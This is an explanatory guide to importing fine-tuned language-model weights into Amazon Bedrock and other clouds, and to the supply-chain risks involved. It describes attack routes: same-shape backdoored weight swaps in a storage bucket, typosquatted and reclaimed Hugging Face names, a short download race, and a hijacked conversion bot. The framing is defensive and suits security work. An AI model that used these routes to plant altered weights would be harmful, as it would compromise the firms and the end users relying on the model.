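# Importing fine-tuned or modified model weights into a cloud account, and the supply-chain risks

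## What a model package contains and who handles it

Custom model import is a cloud service that lets customers use a language model they trained or modified elsewhere without managing the machines that run it. The customer copies the model's files into cloud storage and points the service at them. The provider then makes its own copy and runs it. Amazon sells this as part of Bedrock, its service for running AI models, and AWS's *Use Custom model import to import a customized open-source model* describes it as a way to import models that customers have customised in other environments.

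Several people or organizations have usually handled those files, which exposes the customer to supply-chain attacks. A supply-chain attack compromises a victim through something the victim trusts and takes in. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, CISA (2021), describes how this happens with software. An intruder gets into a vendor's network and plants malicious code in the product before the vendor ships it, as happened with SolarWinds' Orion software, and customers then install the code themselves. NIST's *Cybersecurity Supply Chain Risk Management*, from the US standards agency, lists tampering and counterfeits as examples of hostile threats. For models, these threats are a genuine model that somebody has altered and a model offered under a false name.

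Suppose a firm downloads Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters that Meta released in July 2024. The firm trains it further on private customer records, puts the result in a cloud storage location (the source bucket) and has the provider import it. The model is now old and small, and Epoch AI's *Llama 3.1-8B* page ranks it 197th of the 237 models the research group tracks. But people still use it heavily. Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B* page on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, shows about 1.57 million downloads in a single month.

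### Weights, fine-tuning and adapters

The weights are the numbers that a model learned in training. The architecture is the fixed plan for combining them with the input, and the two together determine what the model outputs. Most of the weights sit in large matrices. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the 8B model has 32 layers, passes text between them as vectors of 4,096 numbers, and widens the vectors to 14,336 numbers inside each layer. A matrix that does this widening therefore holds 4,096 × 14,336, or about 58.7 million, weights, and nobody can tell what it does by reading them.

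NVIDIA gives the parameter count as 8.03 billion, and Meta's instructions are to load the weights in bfloat16, a number format that uses two bytes per parameter. The full set of weights is therefore 16.06 GB.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model. In its full form it can change every weight, so each customised version is another 16 GB. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper method, which *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* (2026) describes as the most widely adopted of its kind. LoRA leaves an original matrix $W_0$ alone and learns a correction to it, which it writes as the product of two thin matrices:

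$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$, with the rank $r$ far smaller than either dimension. For the 58.7-million-weight matrix above and $r = 8$, $B$ and $A$ together hold 8 × (4,096 + 14,336) = 147,456 numbers, about 0.25% as many as the full matrix. $B$ starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the original model. In practice, a constant also scales the correction. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues cut the file saved for each task from 350 GB to 35 MB. Across the models they tested, quality matched or beat that of full fine-tuning.

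The adapter is a set of small matrices that corrects one particular base model, so it is useless by itself. Loading it onto a different version of the base gives undefined behaviour, as Cesarano and Monperrus point out in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026), and no package manager enforces the pairing.

Before the import, the firm can merge the adapter into the base model by computing $W_0 + BA$ once for every adapted matrix and saving the results as ordinary weights. The merged files have the same dimensions as the originals, so their size and structure don't reveal the change. Hu and colleagues note that subtracting $BA$ recovers $W_0$. Similarly, anyone who obtains the firm's merged weights can subtract Meta's public ones to recover the firm's own contribution, up to rounding. That contribution is nearly everything the firm has to keep secret, since Meta's weights are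 free to download.

"Merging" also means averaging several trained models into one without further training. This works only among fine-tuned versions of the same base model, according to *Model Merging* (2026). The merged model inherits from every parent, so a firm that starts from one takes in the work of several strangers.

### The files

A model package is the whole directory that the service imports. The sizes below come from a copy of the base model, *Meta-Llama-3.1-8B*, that Unsloth, a maker of fine-tuning software, uploaded to Hugging Face.

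| File | Size | What it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Four `.safetensors` files (shards) | 4.98, 5.00, 4.92 and 1.17 GB | The weights |
| `model.safetensors.index.json` | 24 kB | Which matrix is in which shard |
| `config.json` | 947 bytes | The dimensions and type of the architecture |
| `generation_config.json` | 235 bytes | Default settings for producing text |
| `tokenizer.json` | 17.2 MB | The vocabulary and the rules for splitting text |
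| `tokenizer_config.json` | 50.6 kB | Tokenizer settings, often with the chat template |
| `special_tokens_map.json` | 459 bytes | The names of control markers |

The shards total 16.07 GB, which agrees with the size calculated from the parameter count. The other files total about 17 MB, roughly a thousandth of the package.

Hugging Face designed safetensors to replace pickle, a Python format that can run code when a program loads it. According to Docs.rs' *Crate safetensors*, a file opens with eight bytes that give the length of a header. The header lists the name, number type, shape and position of each block of numbers, and the numbers follow it. PyTorch's *Safetensors* page adds that the format has no executable content and caps the header at 100 MB, so that a malformed file cannot exhaust the machine's memory. These protections apply only to loading, so a valid safetensors file can still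 contain the wrong numbers.

`config.json` records values such as the model's layer count (32) and vector width (4,096). The loading software uses this file to build an empty model, then fills in the weights. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) compares it to the manifest of a software package. If `config.json` is missing or inconsistent, the model often fails to start, even if the weights are good.

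The tokenizer converts text into the numbers a model takes as input. It cuts the text into pieces (tokens) and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary, which has about 128,000 entries for Llama 3. Training fits the weights to one vocabulary, so a package with the right weights and a different vocabulary gives the model scrambled text. Cesarano and Monperrus write that registries therefore usually version and distribute the weights and vocabulary together.

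The chat template, the least familiar part of the package, converts a conversation into the single sequence of tokens that the model continues. A chat application stores the conversation as a list of messages, each with a role (user, assistant, or system for standing instructions), and the template puts markers around each message. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* compares two models descended from Mistral-7B. One uses a bracketed abbreviation for "instruction" around user messages, and the other uses a marker that names the speaker. Either model would perform drastically worse with the wrong markers.

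A chat template is a small program written in the Jinja language, with loops and conditions. Hugging Face's *Writing a chat template* notes that a template can fetch the current date, that templates for newer models can exceed 100 lines, and that anyone with the package can edit the file directly. The template normally has its own file, `chat_template.jinja`. In an older layout, it is stored inside `tokenizer_config.json`, and Hugging Face's *@huggingface/jinja* library reads it from there. Because the firm starts from a base model, it has to supply a template if it wants a chat assistant.

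Copies of the same model can differ in these small files. PaddleNLP's *Meta-Llama-3.1-8B Files*, a listing from another software library, shows shards of 4.6, 4.7, 4.6 and 1.1 GB, which match Unsloth's after allowing for binary gigabytes. But its `config.json` has 779 bytes against Unsloth's 947, and its `tokenizer.json` is about half the size. Formatting could account for some or all of these differences, but how much can't be determined from file sizes alone. A firm that compared only the weights would treat the two packages as identical.

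Cesarano and Monperrus use the term symbolic artifacts for things an engineer can read and work out, such as configuration files and templates. Weights are trained artifacts, whose behaviour no one can infer from inspection alone. The firm can therefore review a thousandth of its package by reading, and has to test the rest or trust its source.

### Who handles the package

Ajibode (2026), in *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse*, defines the AI supply chain by its actors, upstream and downstream, who publish, find, reuse and govern pre-trained models. For the firm's package they come in this order:

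1. The publisher. Meta trained the model, and its licence lets others modify and redistribute it. The licence also requires anyone who distributes a model built from it to start the new model's name with "Llama", so the name is a sign of ancestry and says nothing about who made the last change.
2. The model hub. Hugging Face stores the files and hands them out. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, counted 1.86 million models there, about 67% of them with a model card, the page of documentation that describes a model.
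3. The converter or quantiser. Some third parties change the file format. Others quantise, meaning that they store each weight with fewer bits to save memory and time. basecompute's *Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct* offers the chat version of the model at 7.7 GB with 8-bit weights and 4.2 GB with 4-bit weights. The firm may skip this party, or may not notice that it hasn't.
4. The fine-tuner. This is the firm's own staff or a contractor, with access to both the weights and the private records.
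5. The storage account. Its administrators decide who can read the source bucket and who can replace files in it while they wait for the import.
6. The cloud provider. It reads the bucket, keeps its own copy and answers requests with it.

The converter is easy to overlook. AWS's *Import custom models in Amazon Bedrock (preview)*, the walkthrough that accompanied the launch of Bedrock's import feature, shows an employee downloading a fine-tuned Mistral model from Hugging Face, uploading it to a bucket and importing it in about ten minutes. The employee took the files from a pull request, a proposed change not yet accepted into the model's main branch, because it contained a safetensors version. There is no sign that anything was wrong with them. But someone other than the model's publisher can open a pull request, so a customer who copied the procedure would need to check who had opened it.

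Published documentation may not give enough detail to check a quantised copy of a model against its original. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) reports an attempt to re-create 23 quantised versions of one small Qwen model from the original weights. Using only the quantisation type named on the model card, the attempt reproduced none of them. It reproduced all 23 bit for bit with the full recipe, which specifies the precision of each block of weights and was missing from the published documentation.

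Real chains can also be longer than six links. Laufer and colleagues traced a family of 147 models back to a single IBM release. That release had 18 direct descendants, 5 of them fine-tuned and 13 quantised, and the family spanned five generations. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reports that 7% of downloads on Hugging Face go to models at least two derivations away from the original. For those models, the publisher the firm recognises may be several steps removed from the files it downloads. The software that trains, converts and serves a model also has suppliers. Cesarano and Monperrus found that a typical set of 48 open-source projects pulled in 11,508 further packages.

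### What the firm needs to protect, and the basic tools

Three security properties matter for a model package. Integrity means that the package has not changed since a known point, such as when Meta released it or when the firm finished training. Authenticity means that it comes from its stated source. Confidentiality means that nobody reads it without permission. These properties can fail separately. For example, an impostor's model can arrive unchanged, and a thief can copy a genuine one without altering it. Meta's weights are public, so only the firm's need confidentiality, both because of what the training cost and because weights can retain traces of the private records.

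A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string called a digest. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a 64-character digest for a 5 GB shard, and flipping one bit of the shard changes the digest completely. Nobody knows a practical way to make another file with the same digest. Comparing a file's digest with a reference digest therefore tests the file's integrity, provided the reference is trustworthy. If the reference is on the same page as the download, whoever replaced the file could have replaced the digest too.

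A digital signature ties a digest to a party. The signer holds a private key and publishes a matching public one. Only the private key can produce the signature, and anyone with the public key can check it, so a valid signature means that the key's holder vouched for exactly these bytes. The checker still has to know whose key it is. Neither a digest nor a signature shows what happened to the file before it was hashed or signed. Cesarano and Monperrus write that the hash of a trained model authenticates the file but gives no information about the process that produced it.

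Encryption at rest protects the confidentiality of the weights. The storage service encrypts the files on its disks with a key, so someone who steals a disk cannot read them. The service decrypts the files for any request that passes its permission check.

That check depends on permission roles. A role is a named set of permissions, such as "read the files in this bucket", that a person or program takes on for a task. For an import, the customer sets up a service role, which the cloud service assumes to read the package. In AWS's walkthrough, the customer can have the console create this role and can follow a link to see what it allows. If the customer gives a role more access than its task needs, anyone who can assume that role gets the extra access. Encryption at rest will not stop them, because the storage service decrypts the files for them.

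## How a cloud import works, step by step

The firm has merged its adapter into Llama 3.1 8B and wants Bedrock to serve the result. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Custom Model Import now generally available* (2024), the import feature left preview on 21 October 2024. Customers prepare the model files, upload them, give Bedrock permission to read them and submit an import job. Bedrock then loads the model when requests come in.

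### Preparing the files

AWS accepts models that differ from the original only in their weights, models with a changed vocabulary (for example, to work in Portuguese or Tamil), and models trained from scratch with different dimensions. All must use an architecture that Bedrock supports. The firm has changed only the weights.

| Limit | Bedrock's rule | The firm's model |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Mistral, Mixtral, Flan, Llama 2 to 3.3, Mllama, GPTBigCode, Qwen2 to Qwen3, gpt-oss | Llama 3.1 |
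| Size of the weights | Under 200 GB for text models, under 100 GB for multimodal ones | 16 GB |
| Context length | Under 128K tokens | 128K tokens, as Meta released it |
| Training software | transformers 4.51.3 | The firm has to use this version |
| Region | Frankfurt, Northern Virginia, Ohio, Oregon | Any of the four |
| Not available | Embedding models, batch inference, CloudFormation | Not needed, except perhaps CloudFormation |

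At two bytes per parameter, 200 GB leaves room for about 100 billion parameters, so the firm could later move to the 70-billion-parameter Llama. AWS requires a context length, the most text a model can handle at once, of less than 128K tokens, but it also lists Llama 3.1 as supported, which Meta built for 128K. The firm may have to lower the context length in `config.json`, or AWS may apply the limit loosely.

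AWS asks customers to fine-tune with version 4.51.3 of Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading and training models. That version dates from April 2025, and AWS presumably specifies it because later versions can write configuration fields that its import service doesn't recognise. Supported regions vary by model. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Custom Model Import now supports OpenAI GPT OSS models* (2025) announced support for OpenAI's two open models in Northern Virginia only.

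CloudFormation is AWS's tool for creating cloud resources from a text file, which colleagues can review before it runs. It doesn't cover imports, so the firm has to use the console or a script, and record elsewhere which files it imported and who approved them.

AWS says the package must contain at least the weights as `.safetensors` files, `config.json`, and three tokenizer files: `tokenizer.json`, `tokenizer_config.json` and `tokenizer.model`. The Llama package described earlier has no `tokenizer.model`, which stores the vocabulary in an older format. AWS doesn't say what happens if a file is missing.

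The firm wants a chat assistant, so it must also put its chat template in `tokenizer_config.json`. Bedrock doesn't supply a default template, according to AWS's *Invoke your imported model*. For a gpt-oss model, `generation_config.json` must also list three end-of-sequence tokens, which mark where an answer stops. An outdated copy that lists only two causes errors when an application calls the model.

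### Upload, permission and the import job

The firm creates a bucket in S3, Amazon's storage service, and uploads its 16 GB of model files. The bucket can belong to a different AWS account, such as a contractor's, according to AWS's *Submit a model import job*. In that case, the other account's administrators control the files until Bedrock has read them.

The next step is to create a service role, which AWS's *Code samples for custom model import* defines with two policies. A trust policy lets the Bedrock service assume the role, and a permissions policy lets the role list the bucket's contents and read its files. The role has no write permission, so the import can't alter the source files. AWS's *Create a service role for importing pre-trained models* adds conditions that limit who can use the role and which bucket it can access.

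The firm then submits the job. AWS's *create_model_import_job*, the reference page for doing this in Python, lists four required inputs: a name for the job, a name for the model, the role, and the S3 address of the files. The firm can also specify labels, a private network for the transfer, its own encryption key, and a token that prevents the same request from running twice.

These inputs don't include an expected digest or a file version, and AWS's command-line equivalent, `create-model-import-job`, has no option for either. S3 can keep old versions of a file, but reading a specific one requires a separate permission (`s3:GetObjectVersion`) that AWS's sample role doesn't include. The job therefore reads whichever version is current when it runs.

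This leaves a gap between checking and importing in which the files can change. Suppose an engineer tests the model on Monday and records the digest of every file. That night, somebody with write access to the bucket replaces one shard with another of the same dimensions. Bedrock imports the replacement on Tuesday and reports the job as complete. The engineer's digests still match the files that were tested, but not the ones that were imported. Checking the digests again just before the job shortens the gap, but somebody could still replace a file after that check.

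AWS has a partial remedy in SageMaker, its service for training and deploying models. SageMaker describes a model's location with a structure called *S3ModelDataSource*, which has optional fields for an ETag. An ETag is an identifier that S3 attaches to a stored file and that changes when the contents change. It is less convenient than a SHA-256 digest because it isn't a plain hash of the contents when a file is uploaded in pieces, as a 5 GB shard normally is. But it could tie a request to particular bytes, and Bedrock's import job has no equivalent.

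Once the job starts, Bedrock detects the model's architecture and checks that it is one Bedrock can run. AWS doesn't describe how the detection works, but it probably relies on `config.json`, which names the architecture. The job takes several minutes, and the firm can follow its status in the console or through the interface.

### A setting that Bedrock changes

For Llama 3 models, Bedrock overrides the `rope_scaling` values in the firm's `config.json`. These values affect how the model represents word order over long texts.

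Llama models represent a token's position by splitting certain internal vectors into pairs of numbers and rotating each pair by an angle that grows with the position. Pair $i$ turns by $\theta_i$ per token, so it completes a full turn every $\lambda_i = 2\pi/\theta_i$ tokens. Depending on the pair, a full turn takes anywhere from a few tokens to many thousands. The difference between two tokens' rotations indicates how far apart they are.

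Meta first trained Llama 3 on texts of up to 8,192 tokens. A longer text would produce angles for the slow pairs that the model had never seen in training, and `rope_scaling` deals with this by slowing them down. Bedrock fixes the original length at 8,192, the factor at 8, and the two cut-offs at 4 and 1, which gives:

$$\theta_i' = \begin{cases} \theta_i & \text{if } \lambda_i < 8192/4 = 2048 \\ \theta_i/8 & \text{if } \lambda_i > 8192/1 = 8192 \end{cases}$$

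Pairs between the two cut-offs get a weighted average of the two speeds.

Meta's configuration for Llama 3.1 8B uses the same four values, so the override affects the firm only if it changed them during fine-tuning. People do change them, usually to extend the context. Meta used a different factor, 32, for the small text models in Llama 3.2, which Bedrock also supports, and AWS doesn't say whether the override applies to these models.

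If it doesn't, the slow pairs turn four times as fast on Bedrock as they did in training. For example, in one slow pair, the angle between two tokens 500 positions apart was about 0.7 degrees in training and would be 2.7 degrees on Bedrock, which may not matter. At 60,000 positions apart, the angle was about 82 degrees in training and would be 330 on Bedrock. A test with short prompts could easily miss the problem, so the firm should run its long-document tests on the imported model as well as on its own machines.

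Digests don't help here, since the `config.json` in the bucket hasn't changed. Bedrock applies different values after reading it.

### Running, idling and deleting

AWS manages and stores the imported model, according to AWS's *Encryption of imported custom models*. By default it encrypts the model with a key that AWS owns, and the firm can add a second layer with its own key. There are now two stored copies of the firm's weights, so later changes to the source bucket, including an intruder's, shouldn't affect the imported copy that users reach. If an intruder changed the weights before the import, cleaning up the bucket isn't enough, and the firm also has to delete the imported model and import a good one.

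The imported model has its own identifier, which the firm's application includes in each request. Models imported since 11 November 2025 accept three request formats. Two take a prompt as plain text, so an application using them for chat has to add the markers around each message itself. The third takes a list of messages and relies on the chat template in the package. AWS also offers Converse, a general interface for chat, but its documentation is inconsistent about Qwen models. The code samples list Qwen among the architectures that work with Converse, while the invocation guide excludes Qwen2.5 and two vision models.

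AWS's *Calculate the cost of running a custom model* explains that Bedrock adds and removes running copies of a model as demand changes, and bills for them in five-minute windows. In a case study of the software company Salesforce, AWS reports that an imported 13-billion-parameter model scaled from one copy to three as simultaneous requests rose from 1 to 32. Throughput rose from 11 to 232 requests a minute, and 95% of requests were answered within 10.4 seconds, up from 7.2.

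If nobody calls the model for a while, typically an hour, Bedrock removes it from the hardware. Bedrock starts restoring it at the next request, and the caller may get a `ModelNotReadyException` error until the model is back. The restore time depends on the model's size and the available hardware. AWS's *How do I troubleshoot the ModelNotReadyException error when I use imported models* notes that customers can't reserve capacity for imported models, and suggests sending an automatic request every 30 to 50 minutes to keep a model loaded.

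When Bedrock restores an idle model, it almost certainly uses AWS's stored copy, not the files in the source bucket. AWS says Bedrock uses the customer's key to decrypt data for inference and loses access to the imported model if the customer withdraws the key. Swapping a file in the bucket while the model is idle should therefore have no effect.

AWS's import guide lists calls to create, describe, list and delete, but none that would let the firm export the model. *GetImportedModel* returns details such as the model's name, architecture, creation time and source location, but neither the weights nor a digest of them. Someone who steals a credential for these calls therefore can't use them to download the model. The calls also give the firm no way to confirm that AWS's copy matches its own, so it should compute its digests before the import and keep a full copy of the package elsewhere.

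The firm can delete the model with a single call that includes the model's name or identifier, but it must delete the files in the source bucket separately. If the firm used its own encryption key, AWS automatically retires the permission that let Bedrock use that key for the model. Neither the code samples nor the encryption guide gives a deadline for AWS to erase the stored copy.

### Imports at Google, Microsoft and DigitalOcean

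Importing a model into Google Cloud is closer to renting a machine. Google Cloud's *Deploy models with custom weights* describes a feature still in Preview. The customer selects a Cloud Storage bucket in its own project, a region and a machine type, and Google deploys the model to an endpoint in that region. The endpoint can be public or reachable only from approved projects. Google's sample configurations keep at least one machine running even when the model is idle, whereas Bedrock shuts idle models down.

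The firm could use this service, since Google's list of base models includes Llama 3.1 8B and 70B. Google accepts `*.bin` files as well as safetensors, although a `.bin` file normally contains pickle data, which can hide code. Google doesn't accept quantised models, which rules out the 4-bit and 8-bit copies that converters publish. As with Bedrock, the sample requests identify the model by its storage path and contain no digest.

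Fireworks AI, a company that specialises in serving open models, runs the models that customers import into Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building AI applications. *Announcing Fireworks AI on Microsoft Foundry* (davevoutila, 2026) introduced the arrangement on Microsoft's blog on 11 March. An administrator first opts the customer's Azure subscription in. A developer then uploads the directory of weights with a command-line tool. The last step in Microsoft's import guide is to deploy the model to Fireworks' infrastructure.

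The firm couldn't use this route for its Llama model. In May 2026, Microsoft supported custom versions of gpt-oss-120b and certain Kimi, GLM and Qwen models, but not of any Llama model. It also accepted only full-weight models, so a customer with an adapter had to merge it into the base model first. The rules on quantised weights are less clear. Microsoft advertises that customers can import them, but Fireworks AI doesn't support the quantisation setting in `config.json` for models that customers upload directly to its platform.

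Microsoft tells customers that it shares data with Fireworks and that they must judge whether this meets their compliance requirements. It excludes the service from its EU Data Boundary commitments on keeping European customers' data in Europe. The service also lacks FedRAMP authorisation, the US government's security approval for cloud services, and Microsoft tells customers not to process payment card data with it. A company whose weights may retain traces of customer records should count Fireworks as another party that handles them. Fireworks says its servers are within Azure, which may limit where the data travels, but a second company still handles it.

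The import may still be in preview. In May 2026, Microsoft called it a public preview, offered no service-level agreement and advised against production use. Fireworks' page from October 2026 doesn't mention a preview, but customers still have to opt in, and the page refers them to Microsoft's guide for the procedure. A customer who needs a service-level agreement should confirm the status with Microsoft.

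DigitalOcean, a smaller cloud provider, lets customers import models from a storage bucket or directly from Hugging Face. According to its guide *How to Import Your Own Models (BYOM)*, the service accepts only safetensors weights and certain accompanying file types, which include `.json`, `.jinja` and `.txt` but not Python or `.bin` files. The guide gives two Qwen architectures as examples of what the service can run, so the firm would need to ask whether it also runs Llama. A team can import 10, 50 or 100 models, depending on its tier, according to DigitalOcean's *Inference Limits*.

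Importing directly from Hugging Face saves a step but gives the customer less control. The customer enters a repository's name or address, and the documented form has no field for choosing a revision. DigitalOcean warns that changes to the source repository can affect the import. The customer may therefore import files that have changed since they tested them.

For a private or restricted repository, the customer must also supply a Hugging Face access token. DigitalOcean stores the token with the model, partly for "model updates when needed", but doesn't explain what an update involves. If it means downloading the files again, the model could change after the customer has approved it. A customer can avoid this risk by downloading and checking the files, then importing them from a bucket, or can at least limit the token to reading that one repository.

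| Service | Weight formats | Adapters | Who serves the model | Who holds the imported copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | `.safetensors` | Not mentioned | AWS | AWS |
| Google Model Garden (Preview) | `.safetensors`, `.bin`; no quantised models | Not mentioned | Google, on a machine type the customer can choose | Original in the customer's bucket; no separate copy mentioned |
| Microsoft Foundry with Fireworks | Not stated; Fireworks' own upload takes `.safetensors` or `.bin` | Not supported | Fireworks, within Azure | Uploaded to Foundry and deployed to Fireworks |
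| DigitalOcean | `.safetensors` | Not mentioned | DigitalOcean, on dedicated machines | DigitalOcean, in storage the customer can't open |

For the services that don't mention adapters, merging before the import is the safe choice.

### What the providers check

The documented checks concern whether a model will run. AWS validates the architecture. Google Cloud warns that a deployment might fail if required files are missing. Microsoft restricts custom models to the architectures on its list. DigitalOcean goes furthest, checking the licence as well as the architecture. Its imports can also fail because of missing files, an unsupported format or an invalid configuration.

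None of these guides mentions checking the model's origin, signature or digest, or testing its behaviour before deployment. The providers may run checks that they don't publish, but customers can't rely on checks without knowing whether they exist or what they cover. The import procedures also have no step where the customer supplies the information an origin check would need, such as the publisher's name or a signature file.

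The format rules provide some security, because a malicious pickle file can't serve as the weights on Bedrock or DigitalOcean. AWS's *Capability 4. Providing secure access, usage, and implementation* recommends safetensors over pickle for imports, and Bedrock's list of required files makes safetensors mandatory. On Google's service, customers have to enforce this rule themselves.

The architecture check does little to protect against a substituted model. Suppose someone replaces the firm's weights with those of another fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B. Both models have the same dimensions, both are stored as valid safetensors shards, and both work with the same `config.json` and tokenizer. Bedrock would detect a supported architecture and complete the import, even if the replacement contained a backdoor, which is planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger.

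The firm could still catch the substitution by testing the model's answers. Some providers offer tools for this but leave customers to run them. DigitalOcean's built-in evaluation works only on models already deployed, so the firm should run its tests on an endpoint that its users can't yet reach.

### Who is responsible for what

Microsoft sets out the division of responsibility most explicitly. It says it doesn't evaluate the safety or security of models deployed through Fireworks and makes no representations about how they behave. Customers are "solely responsible" for deciding whether a model suits their purpose and for any safety and compliance evaluations before production use. davevoutila writes that models Microsoft offers directly do undergo safety and risk assessments, so customers used to Microsoft's own catalogue shouldn't assume that an imported model has had the same scrutiny.

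The other providers' guides are less complete, and most of the duties they give customers concern licences. AWS tells customers to make sure that importing and using a model complies with the model's licence. DigitalOcean has them tick a box accepting the model's terms, and its own licence check covers only whether the service supports that licence. The firm would still have to meet Meta's conditions, including the naming rule if it distributes the model.

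Before a Bedrock import job, the firm chooses the base model, checks where the files came from, and decides who can write to the bucket and what the service role can read. AWS then stores and encrypts its copy, runs the machines and scales the model. The firm tests the model both before and after the job, because Bedrock can serve it with settings that differ from those in the package.

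## How a false or altered model reaches the import

The import services' documented checks test only whether a model will run, so the firm has to catch a false or altered model itself. An attacker can introduce one at any point between an engineer's first search for a base model and the upload of the finished package to the bucket.

### Lookalike names

In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, an open model that finds and redacts personal information in text. A firm preparing to train a model on customer records might well want to use it. The genuine model is at `openai/privacy-filter` on Hugging Face (The Hacker News, 2026). On 7 May, the security company HiddenLayer found a fake at `Open-OSS/privacy-filter`.

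According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the fake repository's page copied OpenAI's description almost word for word, including the link to OpenAI's own documentation. The main difference was an instruction to run a script, which on Windows installed a program that steals passwords. This is typosquatting, the practice of registering a name so close to a trusted one that people mistake it for the original.

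The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer thinks somebody almost certainly inflated both numbers. Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 504 had names made of a first name, a last name and three digits, and another 153 had an adjective, a noun and four digits. These names are strong evidence that the likes were inflated, but only indirect evidence that the downloads were. The download rate is also suspicious, at about 13,500 an hour, roughly six times the average for Llama 3.1 8B. Nobody has published a count of real victims, and 244,000 is probably far too high.

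The attacker needed only a Hugging Face account, and the victim saw a well-documented model at the top of the trending list. A user who followed the link in OpenAI's announcement, instead of using search or the trending list, would have reached the right account.

This check is harder to apply to converted models. HiddenLayer found six more repositories with a nearly identical script, all under an account called `anthfu`. Most were named like community conversions, such as `Qwen3.6-35B-A3B-APEX-GGUF` (GGUF is a file format often used for quantised models). Legitimate conversions also sit under third-party accounts, as Unsloth's copy of Llama does, so an unfamiliar account name is weak evidence that a model is false or altered. The importing firm can avoid the problem by downloading from the original publisher and doing any conversion itself.

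These attackers wanted passwords, and they got them when the victim ran the script, long before any import. A lookalike with altered weights and no script would be harder to notice and could be imported without an error.

### Abandoned account names

Checking the account name doesn't help if the account has changed hands. Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, calls this problem model namespace reuse. A model's address on Hugging Face has the form `Author/ModelName`. No two accounts can have the same author name at once, but a name becomes available again when its owner deletes the account. The attack then goes as follows:

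1. An organisation publishes a model, and other people write its address into their code.
2. The organisation deletes its account.
3. An attacker registers the vacant name and uploads a different model at the old address.
4. Code that requests the model by name downloads the attacker's version.

Between the second and third steps, requests fail with a "not found" error, so somebody may notice. This warning doesn't appear if the organisation first transferred its models to a new owner, for example after an acquisition, because Hugging Face redirects requests from the old address to the new one. If the organisation then deletes its old account and an attacker registers the name, the attacker's repository takes precedence over the redirect, and users start receiving a different model with no interruption.

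Unit 42 tried this on two cloud catalogues. Google's Vertex AI let customers deploy models directly from Hugging Face, and put a green tick next to those it had verified as deployable. Several of the verified models came from Hugging Face accounts that no longer existed. Unit 42 registered one of the account names, uploaded a model containing code that connected back to Unit 42's servers, and deployed it through Vertex AI. The researchers gained access to the container running the model, but from there had only limited access to the rest of Google Cloud.

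The same method worked on Microsoft's platform, then called Azure AI Foundry. The researchers obtained the endpoint's permissions, which gave them initial access to the customer's Azure environment. They also found vulnerable models on Kaggle (Google's data science site) and vulnerable references in thousands of open-source projects.

Unit 42 reported the problem to Google in February 2025. Google now scans daily for models whose authors' accounts no longer exist and blocks their deployment. The scan may miss an attacker who registers a deleted name within hours, because the name may be back in use before the next scan. Unit 42 also notified Microsoft and Hugging Face, but its account describes no fix by either company. Unit 42 warns that anyone who downloads models by name alone is still at risk.

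Bedrock imports a model from a bucket, so the firm risks getting a false or altered model earlier, when it downloads the base model, especially if a training script downloads it again for each run. A DigitalOcean customer who imports directly from Hugging Face faces the same risk during the import.

The best single check is to request a specific commit, a saved state of a repository identified by a digest of its contents and history. The attacker's new repository doesn't contain the old commit, so the request fails, alerting the firm. Unit 42 recommends this kind of pinning and, for sensitive systems, also keeping a scanned copy of the model in storage the customer controls.

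### References that move

Pinning also matters when the account keeps the same owner. The usual loading instruction in Hugging Face's software, `from_pretrained("Author/ModelName")`, fetches the latest commit on the repository's main branch, so what it downloads can change whenever the owner updates the repository. The firm could therefore run the same training script on Monday and Thursday and start from different weights.

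To exploit this, an attacker needs permission to write to the repository, through a stolen access token or a pull request that the owner accepts. TechRadar's *Hugging Face reveals "unauthorized access" to AI model hosting platform* describes an earlier incident in which the company suspected that an intruder had read secrets stored on Spaces, its hosting service for applications. Hugging Face revoked a number of tokens that were among those secrets. With write access, the attacker can upload an altered file and restore the original later. Anyone who inspects the repository after that finds the right files, although the commit history would normally show both changes.

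Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* describes an extreme case that the security company Zafran found in diffusers, a Hugging Face library used mainly for image models. The library made two requests when it fetched a model, but its safety check covered only the result of the first, so an attacker who changed the configuration between the two could get code past the check. The gap lasted about 0.3 seconds, and the attack worked only on first-time downloads. Zafran pointed out that an attacker who briefly made the change on a popular repository and then reverted it could still succeed by chance. Hugging Face released a fix on 1 May 2026.

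Llama 3.1 8B gets 1.57 million downloads a month, or about 36 a minute. At that rate, an average of 0.18 downloads occur during a 0.3-second gap, so the attacker would need five or six tries per victim. Users who load by branch name are exposed for much longer because they receive an altered file for as long as it is in place, which would mean about 360 downloads in ten minutes.

Pinning the commit closes both gaps, provided that every file comes from the pinned commit. However, the firm no longer receives the publisher's corrections automatically, such as the updated `generation_config.json` that gpt-oss models need on Bedrock. To get them, an engineer has to move the pin and review what changed, which is practical for the small text files but much less so for the weights. Pinning also doesn't protect the firm if the original commit was malicious, because every later run will use the same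 files.

### A compromised converter

Hugging Face ran a service that converted models from PyTorch's pickle-based format to safetensors. Anyone could enter the address of a public repository, and an official account called SFconvertbot would open a pull request there with the converted file. To convert a model, the service had to load the original pickle file, which would run any code hidden in it. Trail of Bits' *EleutherAI Security Assessment* (2023), an audit of the safetensors library, listed the conversion tool as vulnerable to arbitrary code execution.

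HiddenLayer's *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face*, published on 21 February 2024, describes a demonstration in which researchers submitted a model with hidden code to the live conversion service. The code contacted a server outside Hugging Face. The conversion bot's access token was stored in the same environment, so an attacker could have sent it out the same way and used it to open pull requests under the official bot's name on any repository. The researchers did not take the token.

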